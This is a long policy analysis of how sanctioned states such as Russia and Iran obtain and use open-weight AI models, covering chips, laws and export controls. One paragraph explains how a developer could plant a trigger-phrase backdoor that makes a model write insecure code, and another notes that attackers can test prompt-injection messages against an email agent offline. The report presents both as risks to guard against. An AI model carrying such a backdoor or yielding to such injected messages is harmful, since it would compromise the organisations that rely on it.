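The three foreign model families, all with published weights, account for 42% of total tokens. This is better evidence of use than a download count, because the tokens come from paying customers' requests, while someone who downloads a model may never run it. Yandex presumably runs the models in its own Russian data centres, which would support the argument that an excluded state can run open-weight models on domestic hardware.

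OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in Russia, but its gpt-oss model processed about one in thirteen tokens on a major Russian platform. OpenAI can't stop this use because Yandex has the model's weights.

Other Russian clouds report rapid growth too. On MWS Cloud, which belongs to the mobile operator MTS, customers used Chinese models 11 times as much in the first half of 2026 as in the whole of 2025, so the average monthly rate was about 22 times as high. Qwen was used most, followed by Z.ai's GLM and Moonshot's Kimi. Cloud.ru, once part of Sberbank's group, said that its total token use had grown 18-fold in less than eight months and that "a significant portion" of demand was for Chinese models. The companies did not give their starting figures, so these multiples could reflect growth from a small base.

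Yandex also reports shares without a total. Because agents use so many tokens, Qwen's 21.2% could represent many customers or a few very heavy users. The platform serves businesses, so its figures cover pupils and patients only if their school or clinic buys through it. The figures leave out companies that run models on their own servers.

People in the industry told Kommersant that Chinese models had nearly caught up with American ones in quality, but also that they cost less and are easier to pay for from Russia. The shares therefore also don't show that customers think Chinese models are the best available.

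### Russian models built from Qwen

The 54% share for Yandex's own models understates how much the platform depends on published weights, because Yandex began training those models from Alibaba's weights. According to company documentation quoted in bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026), training Yandex's Alice AI model from the weights of Qwen3-235B takes "an order of magnitude less time" than starting from random weights.

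Other Russian companies have also built models on Qwen. *Russia's AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability* (Kuteynikov and Popovets, 2026) traces T-Bank's T-Pro and T-Lite and MTS's Cotype to successive generations of Qwen. The newspaper Novaya Gazeta Europe tested the main Russian models and concluded that all except Sberbank's GigaChat were built on Qwen.

Sberbank says it trains GigaChat from scratch, although its engineers say the design is modelled on DeepSeek's. A preview version has 702 billion parameters and uses 36 billion for each token. If Sberbank trained it on 15 trillion tokens, an illustrative figure, the run would have taken about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of what DeepSeek V4-Pro needed. An excluded state can evidently still train a large model, though not one at the frontier.

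Training Russian models has been less rewarding than downloading foreign ones. GigaChat got some fairly basic tasks wrong in Novaya Gazeta's tests, and the Russian models built on Qwen have not done especially well either. Kuteynikov and Popovets find that Russian models are missing from international leaderboards and rank well outside the top ten on Russian-language ones. Several of these models started from Qwen 2.5 or Qwen3, which Alibaba has since replaced. A company that spends months adapting one generation may finish just as the next appears. A Russian office that wants the most capable model it can run locally will often do better with a recent, unmodified foreign model.

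### The chips behind the growth

Russian companies used about six times as much cloud GPU capacity in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier, a rise of 507% according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia is not even a contender in the global AI race* (2026). GPUs are the chips that most AI models run on. Companies also rent them to detect fraud and analyse images, so not all of this growth came from language models.

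The article cites a survey in which Nvidia's A4000 was the most widely used GPU among Russian companies. This 2021 workstation card has 16 GB of memory, enough for a 20-billion-parameter model at 4 bits per weight, which takes up about 10 GB. The card reads 448 GB per second, so it could produce at most 448 ÷ 10 ≈ 45 tokens per second for one user, which is enough to draft letters or answer customers' questions.

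New Western chips are becoming much harder to get in Russia. bne IntelliNews, citing Novaya Gazeta, reported that grey-market imports fell from thousands of servers in 2024 to dozens in 2026. A basic question-and-answer service for Russia's 145 million people would need about 12,000 H20s, scaling up from the earlier estimate for 90 million, and about 2,400 replacements a year if each chip lasted five years. Fifty smuggled servers with eight chips each would supply only 400. Russian companies can buy Chinese chips, as Sberbank is trying to do, but according to the same article they can expect to wait years behind Chinese customers.

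The article adds that Nvidia can now tell which country a chip is in from network latency, the time a signal takes to travel to the chip and back, and can block chips in Russia. If so, Russian users could lose the use of chips they already own. The method presumably works only on a chip that answers signals from outside, so a hospital could protect itself by keeping its server off the internet, though a cloud company would find that harder.

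Electricity is a smaller problem, at least for answering questions. The basic service would use about 11 megawatts, less than 1% of Russian data centres' combined capacity of 1.2 to 1.7 gigawatts. If every user also had an agent for 40 minutes a day, the service would use around 470 megawatts, or more than a quarter of that capacity. Moscow's utilities are already refusing to connect new data centres for lack of capacity.

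Russian companies greatly increased their use of AI while imports of Western chips were collapsing. They probably managed this by using older stock, small cards and some Chinese chips, and by keeping their machines busier. This gives some support to the view that ordinary uses need only modest hardware, but there is a limit to how much more a country can get out of the same chips.

### What Russian companies still buy from abroad

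Many Russian companies pay for closed foreign models, which suggests that open-weight models don't meet all their needs. The Russian technology site CNews reported in November 2026 that businesses spend 100 to 150 million roubles a month on unofficial access to foreign AI (*Российский бизнес тратит 100-150 миллионов в месяц на «серый» доступ*). That is $1.2 million to $1.8 million at about 82 roubles to the dollar.

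The sellers buy access from Chinese middlemen or share official subscriptions among many customers, then take payment in roubles. Their number grew from a handful at the end of 2025 to about 50 by August 2026. Their customers accept long outages, and their requests may pass through three or four intermediaries, any of which could leak them.

A larger trade operates within Russian law. Resellers get access to foreign models through companies or partners abroad and sell it to Russian businesses, which spend about 700 million roubles a month on it. Together, the official and unofficial trades come to roughly $120 million a year, which is also the earlier estimate of the cost of giving 18 million people a basic question-and-answer service on domestic chips.

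The figures come from GP TunneL, a platform for working with AI tools. It may well compete with the unofficial sellers, which would give it an interest in making them sound numerous and risky. Even so, the spending suggests that open-weight models on Russian hardware leave some needs unmet. The buyers probably include many programmers, since the best closed models have their clearest lead in programming.

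Some buyers may be looking for a low price, because unofficial sellers often charge no more than Anthropic or OpenAI would. CNews reports that services sold as Claude or GPT sometimes run partly on the free allowances of other models, including Kimi. Customers who can't tell Kimi from Claude could presumably have managed with an open-weight model.

### Russia's AI law

In early 2026 it looked as though the Russian government might bar its companies from using foreign models, but it dropped the idea of a ban in June. CNews reported at the time that the government had also decided not to require Russian models in every information system in the country. Foreign systems already used in sensitive sectors may stay until 2032, provided that all their data remains in Russia. A downloaded model can easily meet that condition, unlike one hosted abroad.

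President Putin signed the resulting law on 26 July, and it took effect on 1 September. Kuteynikov and Popovets explain that the law applies to general-purpose models with at least a billion parameters, including foreign ones offered to users in Russia. That threshold is very low, since a model of that size fits on a phone.

The law offers developers two kinds of official status, "sovereign" and "national". For either, the developer must be a Russian company, and it must generate and store the model's answers in Russian-owned data centres in Russia. Officials must also find that the model conforms to Russian law and to "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". Under the procedure, which was still in draft in October, developers would disclose how their models and filters work, accredited laboratories would question the models and try to get round their safeguards, and the digital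 ministry would decide.

The two statuses differ in how much foreign technology they permit. According to bne IntelliNews, a Russian company must control every stage of a sovereign model's development, while a national model may contain foreign components if they are open-source. Russian companies can therefore build on Chinese weights and still have their models officially recognized as national. Without this status, most of the country's models could not be recognized.

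Russia's digital minister, Maksut Shadaev, expects at least two sovereign models and several national ones to be registered in spring 2027, Dmitry Tserkovny reports in *Весной 2027 года в России зарегистрируют как минимум две суверенные модели ИИ* (2026). If GigaChat is the only major Russian model that doesn't start from Qwen, it isn't clear what the second sovereign model would be. Sberbank could register two versions, another company could train a model from scratch, or officials could interpret the definition loosely.

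Shadaev also wants schools, hospitals, government offices and critical infrastructure to give priority to registered models. This could matter more to ordinary users than the wording of the statuses. If a hospital had to use GigaChat when it could have run a better Qwen model on the same machine, its patients would be worse off because of a decision in Moscow, not because of the chip controls. The national status reduces this risk, since a hospital could choose a registered model built on Qwen.

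The law has domestic critics too. Natalya Kasperskaya, who heads the software company InfoWatch, thinks it will entrench Sberbank and Yandex. The economist Aleksei Kiselev of Carnegie Politika blames Russia's poor showing in AI on weak institutions, not a lack of talent. According to bne IntelliNews, he thinks more computing power wouldn't rescue the country's ambitions unless those institutions change. His view is a useful corrective for people on both sides of the argument about chip denial, who tend to treat chips as the main thing separating Russia from the leaders.

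### Iran's national platform

Iran unveiled a prototype of a national AI platform on 15 March 2025. According to Iran International's *Iran unveils national AI platform prototype* (2025), the government developed it with Sharif University of Technology, and nearly 100 researchers and experts took part. The plan was to test it during 2025, open it to specialists and technology companies, then release a public trial version, and finish in March 2026.

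Officials described the platform as open-source, said that it ran on Iranian infrastructure, and promised that it would keep working under sanctions or if the country lost its internet connection. Hamidreza Rabiei, who heads a government research institute, said that it would run on Iran's domestic network and used no API from any foreign platform, meaning that it did not send users' questions to a model on foreign servers. Hossein Afshin, the vice-president for science, said, "If they want to sanction us, Iran has already obtained this technology."

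All of this is technically plausible, since a data centre in Tehran could serve a downloaded model to the whole country over a domestic network. The project began in October 2024, according to Biometric Update's *Iran rolls out AI platform prototype amid facial recognition surveillance accusations*, and its engineers showed a demonstration to Ali Khamenei, then the Supreme Leader, in late January 2025. Three or four months is ample time to install a published model but very little to assemble a team, collect data and train a capable one, which suggests that the engineers did not start from scratch.

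But "open-source" could refer to the software that runs the models, the models themselves, or both, and neither report names a model. The reports also don't give the number of chips, test results or the number of users. By March 2025, the public had seen only a demonstration and a ceremony, not a service that a doctor in Shiraz, for example, could use. The announcement that the platform works without the internet doesn't prove that it does.

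Hossein Asadi, who represented Sharif University in the project, admitted that Iran was doing badly in AI compared with its neighbours, citing a decline in research articles and slow growth in the number of AI companies.

The final version was due in the first weeks of the war with the United States and Israel, which began on 28 February 2026. Relying on domestic hardware is risky in a war because data centres are large, need a lot of power and are hard to rebuild under an embargo, although copies of the weights are easy to hide and replace. Iran generates most of its electricity from gas, and Iran International later reported that the country was facing its first winter after the war with a third of its gas capacity gone. A basic national service would draw only about 7 megawatts, so the government could probably keep one running if it chose to, but schools and clinics would still need power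 for their own computers.

A platform that works when the internet is down is also convenient for a government that itself shuts the internet down. Iranians would benefit from being able to keep translating documents and writing code during a shutdown, but the state would control the model and could read their queries.

Kiselev notes that sanctions on Iran in the 2010s at first set off a technology boom, with local equivalents of Amazon and Uber, until members of the elite seized the successful businesses. An entrepreneur who builds a good Persian tutoring service on a downloaded model may have to worry about seizure as well as the supply of chips.

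### What Microsoft's figures measure

People often cite Microsoft's estimates of DeepSeek's market share as evidence that Chinese AI has filled the gap in excluded states. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) gives figures for China, Belarus, Cuba and Russia, and ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026) adds Iran and Syria. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) updates its estimates of the share of working-age people who use generative AI, but not of DeepSeek's market share.

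| Country | AI use, first half of 2025 | AI use, first quarter of 2026 | DeepSeek's market share, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 15.4% | 16.4% | 89% |
| Iran | 9.6% | 12.6% | 25% |
| Belarus | 7.6% | 9.6% | 56% |
| Russia | 7.6% | 9.5% | 43% |
| Syria | 6.7% | 7.5% | 23% |
| Cuba | 5.7% | 6.7% | 49% |
| World | 15.1% | 17.8% | Not given |

*Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft estimates AI use. Microsoft starts with diagnostic data from Windows computers whose owners have agreed to share it, and counts how many of them visit at least one site on a list of AI sites. It then multiplies this by the share of people who have a computer or tablet, and scales the result up to include phones.

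Suppose 10% of a country's Windows users visit AI sites and half of working-age people have a computer. Microsoft would then estimate that 5% of working-age people use AI on a computer. If phones carry 1.5 times as much web traffic as computers, it assumes that another 7.5% use AI on a phone. After subtracting a little for people who use both, it estimates that about 12% use AI, and more than half of that figure comes from phone use it did not observe.

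In some countries, few Windows users share their data. Where the proportion who do is below the world average, Microsoft mixes the global rate of AI use into the country's figure. If the proportion were a quarter of the average, the global rate would make up three quarters of the country's figure for Windows users. Misra and colleagues warn that data from Russia, Iran and parts of China is limited, so small differences between these countries mean very little. They also give no formula for DeepSeek's market share, which could be a share of users, visits or time.

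These figures do not measure the use of models running on domestic hardware. A student in Havana who opens DeepSeek's website is using a hosted model, and would get the same help if there were no AI chips in Cuba.

A Cuban hospital that ran V4-Flash on its own server would not appear in Microsoft's figures, because its staff would not be visiting a listed site. The 2025 list includes Russian services such as GigaChat and Yandex's Alice, and Chinese ones such as DeepSeek, but nothing from Iran, Cuba, Belarus or Syria. Microsoft therefore measured only the use of foreign services in those four countries, and even a fully successful national platform in Iran would not have changed Iran's figure.

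Microsoft attributes DeepSeek's spread partly to its published weights and partly to its free chatbot, which requires no credit card. The chatbot probably accounts for most of the spread. ClickOrlando notes that DeepSeek was often popular where it came as the default chatbot on phones from Chinese companies such as Huawei, and people who use a preinstalled chatbot are unlikely to have chosen it for its open weights.

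The estimates are still relevant to everyday needs, since a chatbot can help a pupil with homework wherever its chips are. A free Chinese chatbot gives people in excluded states much of what a model on domestic hardware would, and requires less work from their governments. Access is less secure, however, because DeepSeek could end the service at any time. Users in these states also share DeepSeek's chips with its Chinese customers, so American chip controls on China may make the service slower or less available to Cuban students too.

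DeepSeek has a modest share of AI use in Iran. About three quarters of measured use there was of other foreign services, which may well include American ones that Iranians reach through VPNs, which hide a user's country. AI use also grew faster in Iran than in the other excluded states, and 31% more of its working-age population used AI in early 2026 than in the first half of 2025. If Microsoft's figure is roughly right, about 8 million Iranians now use AI. If each used 5,000 tokens a day, serving them from inside Iran would take around 3,000 H20s.

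The low rates of use are hard to attribute to the denial of chips. Belarus's rate is less than a third of neighbouring Poland's 31%, but Ukraine, which can buy American chips, is slightly below Belarus at 9.4%. Iraq's rate, 12.5%, is almost level with Iran's. Misra and colleagues found that AI use closely tracks income across countries. American companies also refuse to offer their chatbots in several excluded states, which affects these figures much more directly than a shortage of chips does.

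### Belarus, Cuba, Syria and North Korea

There is little evidence that anyone in these four countries runs published models on domestic hardware. This doesn't show that nobody does, because a clinic or ministry can install a model without telling anyone.

Belarus is probably the best placed of the four. In 2025 the rate of AI use was 8% among people with internet access and almost the same across the whole population, which implies that nearly everyone is online. It has software companies that could set up a model without help, and many of its businesses could use the Russian-language services already sold in Moscow. Renting a Qwen model from a Russian cloud would still leave it dependent on a foreign provider, though a friendlier one than most.

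Cuba has more basic problems with internet access, electricity and money. In 2025, 7.9% of Cubans with internet access used AI, compared with 24% in the Dominican Republic, so poor connections explain only part of the difference. A small model on a clinic's own computer could help most where the connection is unreliable, as long as the clinic had electricity. The 750 H20s needed for a basic national service are few by world standards but would be a large purchase for a poor state under embargo.

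Syria is no longer an excluded state. If Syrians began to use much more AI once suppliers could sell to them, the change would give some idea of how much exclusion had limited their use. There is little sign of this so far. AI use rose from 6.7% to 7.5% between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, a slower rise than worldwide. The comparison will always be imperfect, because war also destroyed much of what people need to use a chatbot, and licences for advanced chips may take years to arrive.

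North Korea doesn't appear in Microsoft's tables. Few of its people can reach the global internet, so counting visits to foreign websites would reveal almost nothing about them. A downloaded model suits such a country unusually well, because one person could bring it in on a disk and the state could run it on its internal network. It might help engineers translate foreign manuals or serve only the security services, and outsiders would struggle to tell which.

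## Whether new weights will keep being published, and on what terms

A software company in Minsk can keep a downloaded model indefinitely, but it has no claim on next year's model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) treats the impossibility of recalling published weights as a danger. For a state denied advanced chips, it guarantees continued access, but only to the models the state already has.

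### How a downloaded model ages

Weights don't wear out, but the model's knowledge goes out of date. A clinic can cope with this if its software looks up drugs in a list that somebody keeps current. Programming help is harder to keep current, because the model learned from old code and new versions of languages and code libraries change thousands of small details. An excluded state could train the model further on recent text, which takes little computation, but the model can lose some of its earlier skills.

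Flaws in a downloaded model also remain until somebody retrains it, whereas every user of a hosted model gets the fix when the provider makes one. Someone who wants to trick a tax office's email agent can download the same open-weight model and try messages on it until one works. The office's engineers can filter incoming mail or limit what the agent may do, but neither removes the weakness.

If publication stopped and better models kept halving the hours needed for a job every year, as in the earlier illustration, the Minsk company would go from needing 1.4 times its rival's hours to 2.8 times after one year and 11 times after three. It would lose its foreign contracts long before then. An end to publication would hurt exporters much sooner than patients, because a nurse whose software catches diagnostic errors would still get the same help from it.

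### American law on published weights

The US Export Administration Regulations mostly exempt published material, including technology and software posted on a public website with no restriction on passing it on. Without that exemption, offering weights to foreigners could require a licence. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains that BIS has long treated making software available for download abroad as an export. BIS did not treat it as an export when a foreigner used software on an American server without receiving any code.

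Cheung and Wang report that Chinese legal scholars have noticed the exemption and argue that uploading weights to Hugging Face, the American site where most developers publish their models, counts as publication under American law.

The diffusion rule of January 2025 required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), but BIS stated in the rule that published weights would remain exempt. The rule would have covered Grok 4, which was trained with 5 × 10²⁶ operations. DeepSeek V4-Pro was trained with about a tenth of the threshold, so the rule would not have covered it even if it had been a closed American model. The rule also placed no new restrictions on using hosted models.

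On 13 May 2025 the Trump administration's Commerce Department issued a press release saying that it would not enforce the diffusion rule and planned to rescind it. People usually describe this as the rescission, but the rule was still on the books a year later, when Congress's auditors at the GAO reviewed it. Their decision, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), also concluded that the department should have submitted the press release to Congress, because a blanket promise not to enforce a rule is itself a rule. BIS formally repealed most of the diffusion rule on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster notes that the repeal removed the export classification for AI model weights, and with it the only standing control written specifically for them.

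The First Amendment might make it difficult for a future US administration to restrict published weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing scheme in case they do.

### Downloading from an embargoed country

Sanctions are a separate body of law, and the Treasury's rules on Iran forbid Americans to supply services as well as goods. Congress has exempted "information or informational materials", such as books and films, but no court seems to have decided whether weights qualify. The Treasury applies the exemption only to finished works, so the exemption might cover a model that is already public but would not cover one that an American company adapted for a hospital in Tehran.

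Download sites have little reason to test whether the law lets them serve users in embargoed countries. A site earns nothing when someone in Iran downloads a free file, and it risks a fine. American technology companies' terms commonly exclude users in these countries, and some companies block them even where the law might allow access.

This is more a nuisance than a barrier for anyone who only wants the file. Chinese sites such as Alibaba's ModelScope host many of the same models. The MIT and Apache licences don't exclude any country, so someone in Istanbul may download a model and give a copy to someone in Tabriz. V4-Flash takes up about 160 GB and fits on a cheap portable drive. Paid support and answers from the developer's engineers are harder to replace, since they come with an account in good standing.

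### Two hosted models disappear for 19 days

In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, the clearest example of how much easier it is to withdraw a hosted model than published weights. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order arrived on 12 June and covered even the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

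The government's letter did not explain its security concern in any detail. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, and said the demonstration it reviewed had revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. The order was also hard to reconcile with BIS's established view that remote use is not an export.

The models returned nineteen days later. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the department had relaxed the controls after working with Anthropic for two weeks to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests. Customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

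The administration has since set up a broader system for approving models but had not published the framework by mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls it a "de facto" licensing system and says it is unclear which models it covers or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

Excluded states lost little from the June order because they already had little lawful access. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers its models in China (Gordon, 2026, *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*). But the order was good publicity for downloadable models. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 just afterwards, and its shares rose by more than 30% in a day.

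### The dispute over Kimi K3

A month later Washington was arguing about whether to act against published Chinese models. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. Within a day it had replaced Fable 5 at the top of a well-known leaderboard for website coding, the first Chinese model to do so, according to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Moonshot released the weights on 27 July.

Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, lists the responses that the administration was reportedly considering:

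- putting Moonshot on the Entity List, which restricts what exporters may sell to a company;
- an executive order making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models;
- financial sanctions, which the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said were "on the table".

Tech Policy Press reported that officials presented such measures as retaliation for alleged distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. American companies accuse Chinese ones of distilling closed American models on a large scale without permission.

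More than 230 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Meta, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against restricting open models. It is dated 24 July, three days before Moonshot released the weights. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote a reply. The letter argues that open weights let a hospital or small business use capable AI without paying frontier prices for every task, and that they prevent a few companies from controlling the technology. It concedes that developers lose control of the weights once they release them and that modified versions are hard to trace, but calls prohibition the wrong response. It also asks policymakers to distinguish ordinary distillation from theft.

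The letter never mentions China. Its signatories could believe America should have open models without believing Americans should use Moonshot's, so the letter is weaker evidence of support for Chinese models than the list of names suggests.

None of the three measures appears to have taken effect by late November. Sharma found in September that every restriction Congress had passed worked through the government's own purchasing. One example is a defence law that ordered DeepSeek's models removed from Pentagon systems within 30 days. Sharma also doubts that a ban on downloading would be lawful.

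An excluded state could keep using K3 under any of these measures, and a Chinese site could keep distributing it. The harm would come later, because Moonshot would have less money and computing power for its next model, and less reason to publish it. Being put on the Entity List would make it harder for the company to buy chips, and liability for hosting would reduce the fees it can charge American cloud companies under K3's licence.

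### Why Chinese companies publish

Publishing weights helps companies that are short of chips. Webster (2026) observes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that a start-up with limited hardware struggles to serve its customers and train its next model at the same time. If it publishes the weights, other companies can serve some of those customers on their own machines. The start-up gains a reputation that attracts investors and staff, and perhaps a share of the hosting revenue.

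Foreign customers also trust a model more when they can run it themselves. Zhipu (Z.ai) kept its flagship model closed in 2024 but switched to open weights after DeepSeek's success. Its product director, Li Zixuan, told an interviewer that a Chinese company must offer open models to enter the American market because "people just don't accept your API", meaning the hosted service. Publishing the weights need not ruin the hosted business, since Moonshot's paid API revenue has reportedly tripled since it released K3.

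Larger companies have weaker reasons to publish. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. Alibaba wants to attract customers to its own cloud, and earlier in 2026 it offered the most powerful Qwen 3.6 model only as a hosted service. It resumed publishing its largest models with Qwen 3.8, but now seeks a share of revenue from companies that host them. Cheung and Wang describe an argument inside Alibaba in January between engineers who wanted to release everything and managers who were more interested in revenue from the hosted service.

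American chip controls may be encouraging Chinese start-ups to publish their weights. If the start-ups could buy all the chips they wanted, more of them might decide they could serve the world themselves and close their models. Relaxing the controls on China could therefore produce better Chinese models but leave Cuba with fewer to download. The strength of this effect is hard to judge, since the start-ups would still need foreigners to trust them.

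### Why Beijing allows it

The Chinese government has its own reasons to support open weights. In 2025 America's four biggest technology firms put $350 billion or more into AI, against less than $40 billion from comparable Chinese firms. Foreign developers who improve Chinese models make up for some of that gap. Chinese chipmakers can also tune their hardware to published models, and free models win goodwill in poorer countries. In July, 29 countries became founding members of the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization. Cheung and Wang expect it to provide mainly access to models.

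Chinese officials also value being able to run models offline on classified data, with no foreign provider able to cut them off. This gives Chinese banks and ministries a good reason to hold weights, but the weights don't need to be public for that. Alibaba could deliver Qwen to the Chinese army on a disk and publish nothing. If Beijing came to think that publication was dangerous, this motive would not stop it from restricting releases.

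Both sides could find support in President Xi Jinping's speech in Shanghai on 17 July. Xi urged countries to encourage open source, then called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI secure. Webster reads this as a tension the government has not resolved.

### What could end it

The Commerce Ministry had already called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to their most advanced models. Reuters revealed the talks in early July, and CNAS says the options went as far as barring public release. Officials also suggested treating leaks or theft of AI technology as a national security offence.

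Several Chinese scholars propose tiered release, with rules that depend on how capable or sensitive a model is. Chen Bing of Nankai University outlined one version at a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May. In Chen's version, basic, general-purpose models would need only registration. Frontier models would need a security assessment and face export controls, and models that bear directly on national security would mostly stay closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, would ban the release of any weights that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find weaknesses in computer systems.

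Tiered release would be tolerable for a clinic in Havana, which needs a small model that reads a drug list correctly. It would be worse for the company in Minsk, because models that are good at programming also tend to be good at finding software vulnerabilities, so Beijing could hold back the best coding models first.

Webster considers political dissent unlikely to push Beijing to act, because the authorities already watch the Chinese internet closely and the best models need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity. A cyberattack traced to a Chinese model is a more plausible trigger, as is a demonstration that a model can help someone design a pathogen. Even then, the government could require developers to remove dangerous knowledge from training data instead of ending publication. Officials may also expect American companies to run into new dangers first, since their models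 are ahead, which would give Beijing time to stop a release.

An engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing the largest models changes little, because most people lack the computing power to do serious damage with them. That argument weakens as models small enough to run on a laptop, such as Qwen 3.8 27B, become nearly as capable as much larger ones.

### The draft catalogue of 16 October

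On 16 October 2026 two Chinese ministries published a draft revision of the country's catalogue of technologies that exporters may not sell abroad, or may sell only with permission. Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) counts 40 additions, 23 of them in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) puts 14 of the 40 in the prohibited category and 26 in the restricted one. For AI, the draft and the ministry's explanation of it amount to this:

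| Technology or activity | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data | Prohibited |
| Core technology of agents serving critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Prohibited |
| "Important" large models, some AI chip design, voiceprint recognition | Restricted |
| Exports of open-source technology | Simplified licensing |
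| Technology already public through open source, academic papers or other means | Exempt |
| Access through APIs, websites, apps and online software services | Exempt |

The description of large models as "important" comes from a researcher interviewed by Global Times, and much may depend on how officials define the word. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

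The draft's exemption for public technology clearly covers weights that developers have already published, such as those of K3 and GLM-5.3, which are on thousands of disks. It is much less clear whether the exemption covers new releases, because a model's weights aren't public before the upload. The draft also offers simplified licensing for open-source exports, which would need no licence if the exemption covered every new release. The most likely reading is that developers of models containing restricted technology would need permission to publish, though perhaps on easy terms.

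The draft would also leave hosted access unrestricted while placing conditions on transferring the technology. A Chinese company would then find it simpler to sell customers in Russia an account than to publish the model's weights. Russians could still use the model for their work, but Beijing could cut off their access.

The consultation closed on 15 November. It is unclear whether the ministries have since adopted the catalogue, or with what changes. Exporters had to begin registering some transfers on 16 October, before the catalogue was final.

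Chinese developers will probably keep publishing the weights of new general-purpose models for the next year or two, since neither the draft nor the proposals for tiered release would stop them. It is less certain that they will release their best models, so an excluded government would be foolish to count on a near-frontier model every six months.

### Whether Europe could fill the gap

If Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, a ministry could still handle translation and routine letters with European models, such as Mistral Large 3 or the Swiss Apertus models, or with the smaller American models from Google and Nvidia. None of these would replace K3 for difficult programming.

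Other governments would struggle to take over, because many of them build on the same Chinese and American weights. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Fifty of them are building large language models, and 40 of those disclose how they are doing it. Seventeen started from scratch, 19 from an existing open-weight model and 4 did both, so more than half of the 40 relied at least partly on weights someone else had published.

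The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, warns that Europeans who adopt Chinese weights uncritically are only exchanging one dependency for another. Excluded states have fewer alternatives to Chinese weights. European governments have joined the sanctions on Russia and Belarus, so they would find it awkward to fund models intended for Russian hospitals. They could still fund models for everyone and accept that Russians will download them.

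### What comes with the weights

A downloaded model reflects its developer's choices. Chinese models have some adherence to Beijing's political line trained into their weights, as Webster notes, so a pupil in Havana who asks one about Taiwan or Tiananmen Square may get Beijing's answer or none. This matters little for translating a plumbing manual but could do a lot of harm to a history course. Retraining can remove some of the bias, though a government with strict censorship may prefer to add its own.

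Hidden flaws are harder to find. A developer could train a model on examples in which a rare phrase is always followed by insecure code. The model would then write safe code until someone used the phrase. This behavior would be spread across billions of numbers that look like any others, and ordinary tests would miss it unless they happened to include the phrase. A hospital can reduce the risk by keeping the model off the internet and having people check what it does. The risk is greater for a software company that ships code written by the model to clients.

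Huawei's telephone equipment, which American officials feared would be used for spying, is a useful precedent. Sharma finds no publicly confirmed case of China using a Huawei backdoor to spy, and argues that the equipment was a source of power because countries depended on their supplier. Congress first set aside $1.9 billion to remove Chinese equipment from rural American networks, but approved costs grew to $4.98 billion.

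Replacing a model is much easier. Sharma says that moving a Chinese model onto American chips still takes days, and an office that dislikes Qwen can try Gemma the same afternoon. But the chips, cloud services and trained engineers around a model are harder to replace, and China is assembling all of these. In August 2025 DeepSeek released a model in a number format designed for the next generation of Chinese chips. Eight Chinese chipmakers had V4 running on the day it came out. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, openly hopes that countries that take the models will also accept Chinese technical standards.

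The United States has leverage too. In 2025 Malaysia's government announced a sovereign AI system that ran DeepSeek on Huawei chips, then withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure.

Russia and Iran need not fear such pressure, because Washington already denies them nearly everything it could withhold. China is also the only country they can buy from in quantity. Ethiopia, which relied on the Chinese company ZTE for its telephone network, regained some bargaining power by giving part of the next contract to Huawei. A Russian bank could similarly divide its business between Alibaba and DeepSeek, but both answer to China's Commerce Ministry.

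### A promised supply

Diplomats dealt with a similar worry about nuclear fuel by creating a reserve. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) owns a bank of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, which opened in 2017 and received its fuel in 2019. It holds 90 tonnes, roughly enough for the core of one large reactor. Donors paid about $150 million for the bank. A country can buy from it at market prices if exceptional circumstances cut off its supply and it can't get fuel elsewhere. The country must also accept full inspections, and the agency must not have found it diverting material. No country is known to have used the bank, but it is meant to make buyers less afraid of being cut off.

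A bank for today's weights would be almost free, since all the leading open models would fit on a shelf of disks. It would also be nearly pointless, because anyone can make the same collection. The promise would have to cover models that don't exist yet:

- **Quality.** It should name a standard rather than a model, such as accurate translation and reliable reading of drug lists in Persian, Korean, Spanish and Russian.
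- **Timing.** Users would need a new model perhaps once a year, and fixes for serious flaws sooner.
- **Custody.** Several countries should hold copies and publish digital fingerprints of the files, so that users can check that nobody has altered them.
- **Chips.** The promise would have to include replacement chips for running the models.

A bank of published weights would have to serve everyone, whereas the IAEA can refuse to sell uranium to a country that breaks its rules. Governments would therefore deposit only models they were willing to let any army have. That would rule out frontier models but probably not models that tutor or translate well.

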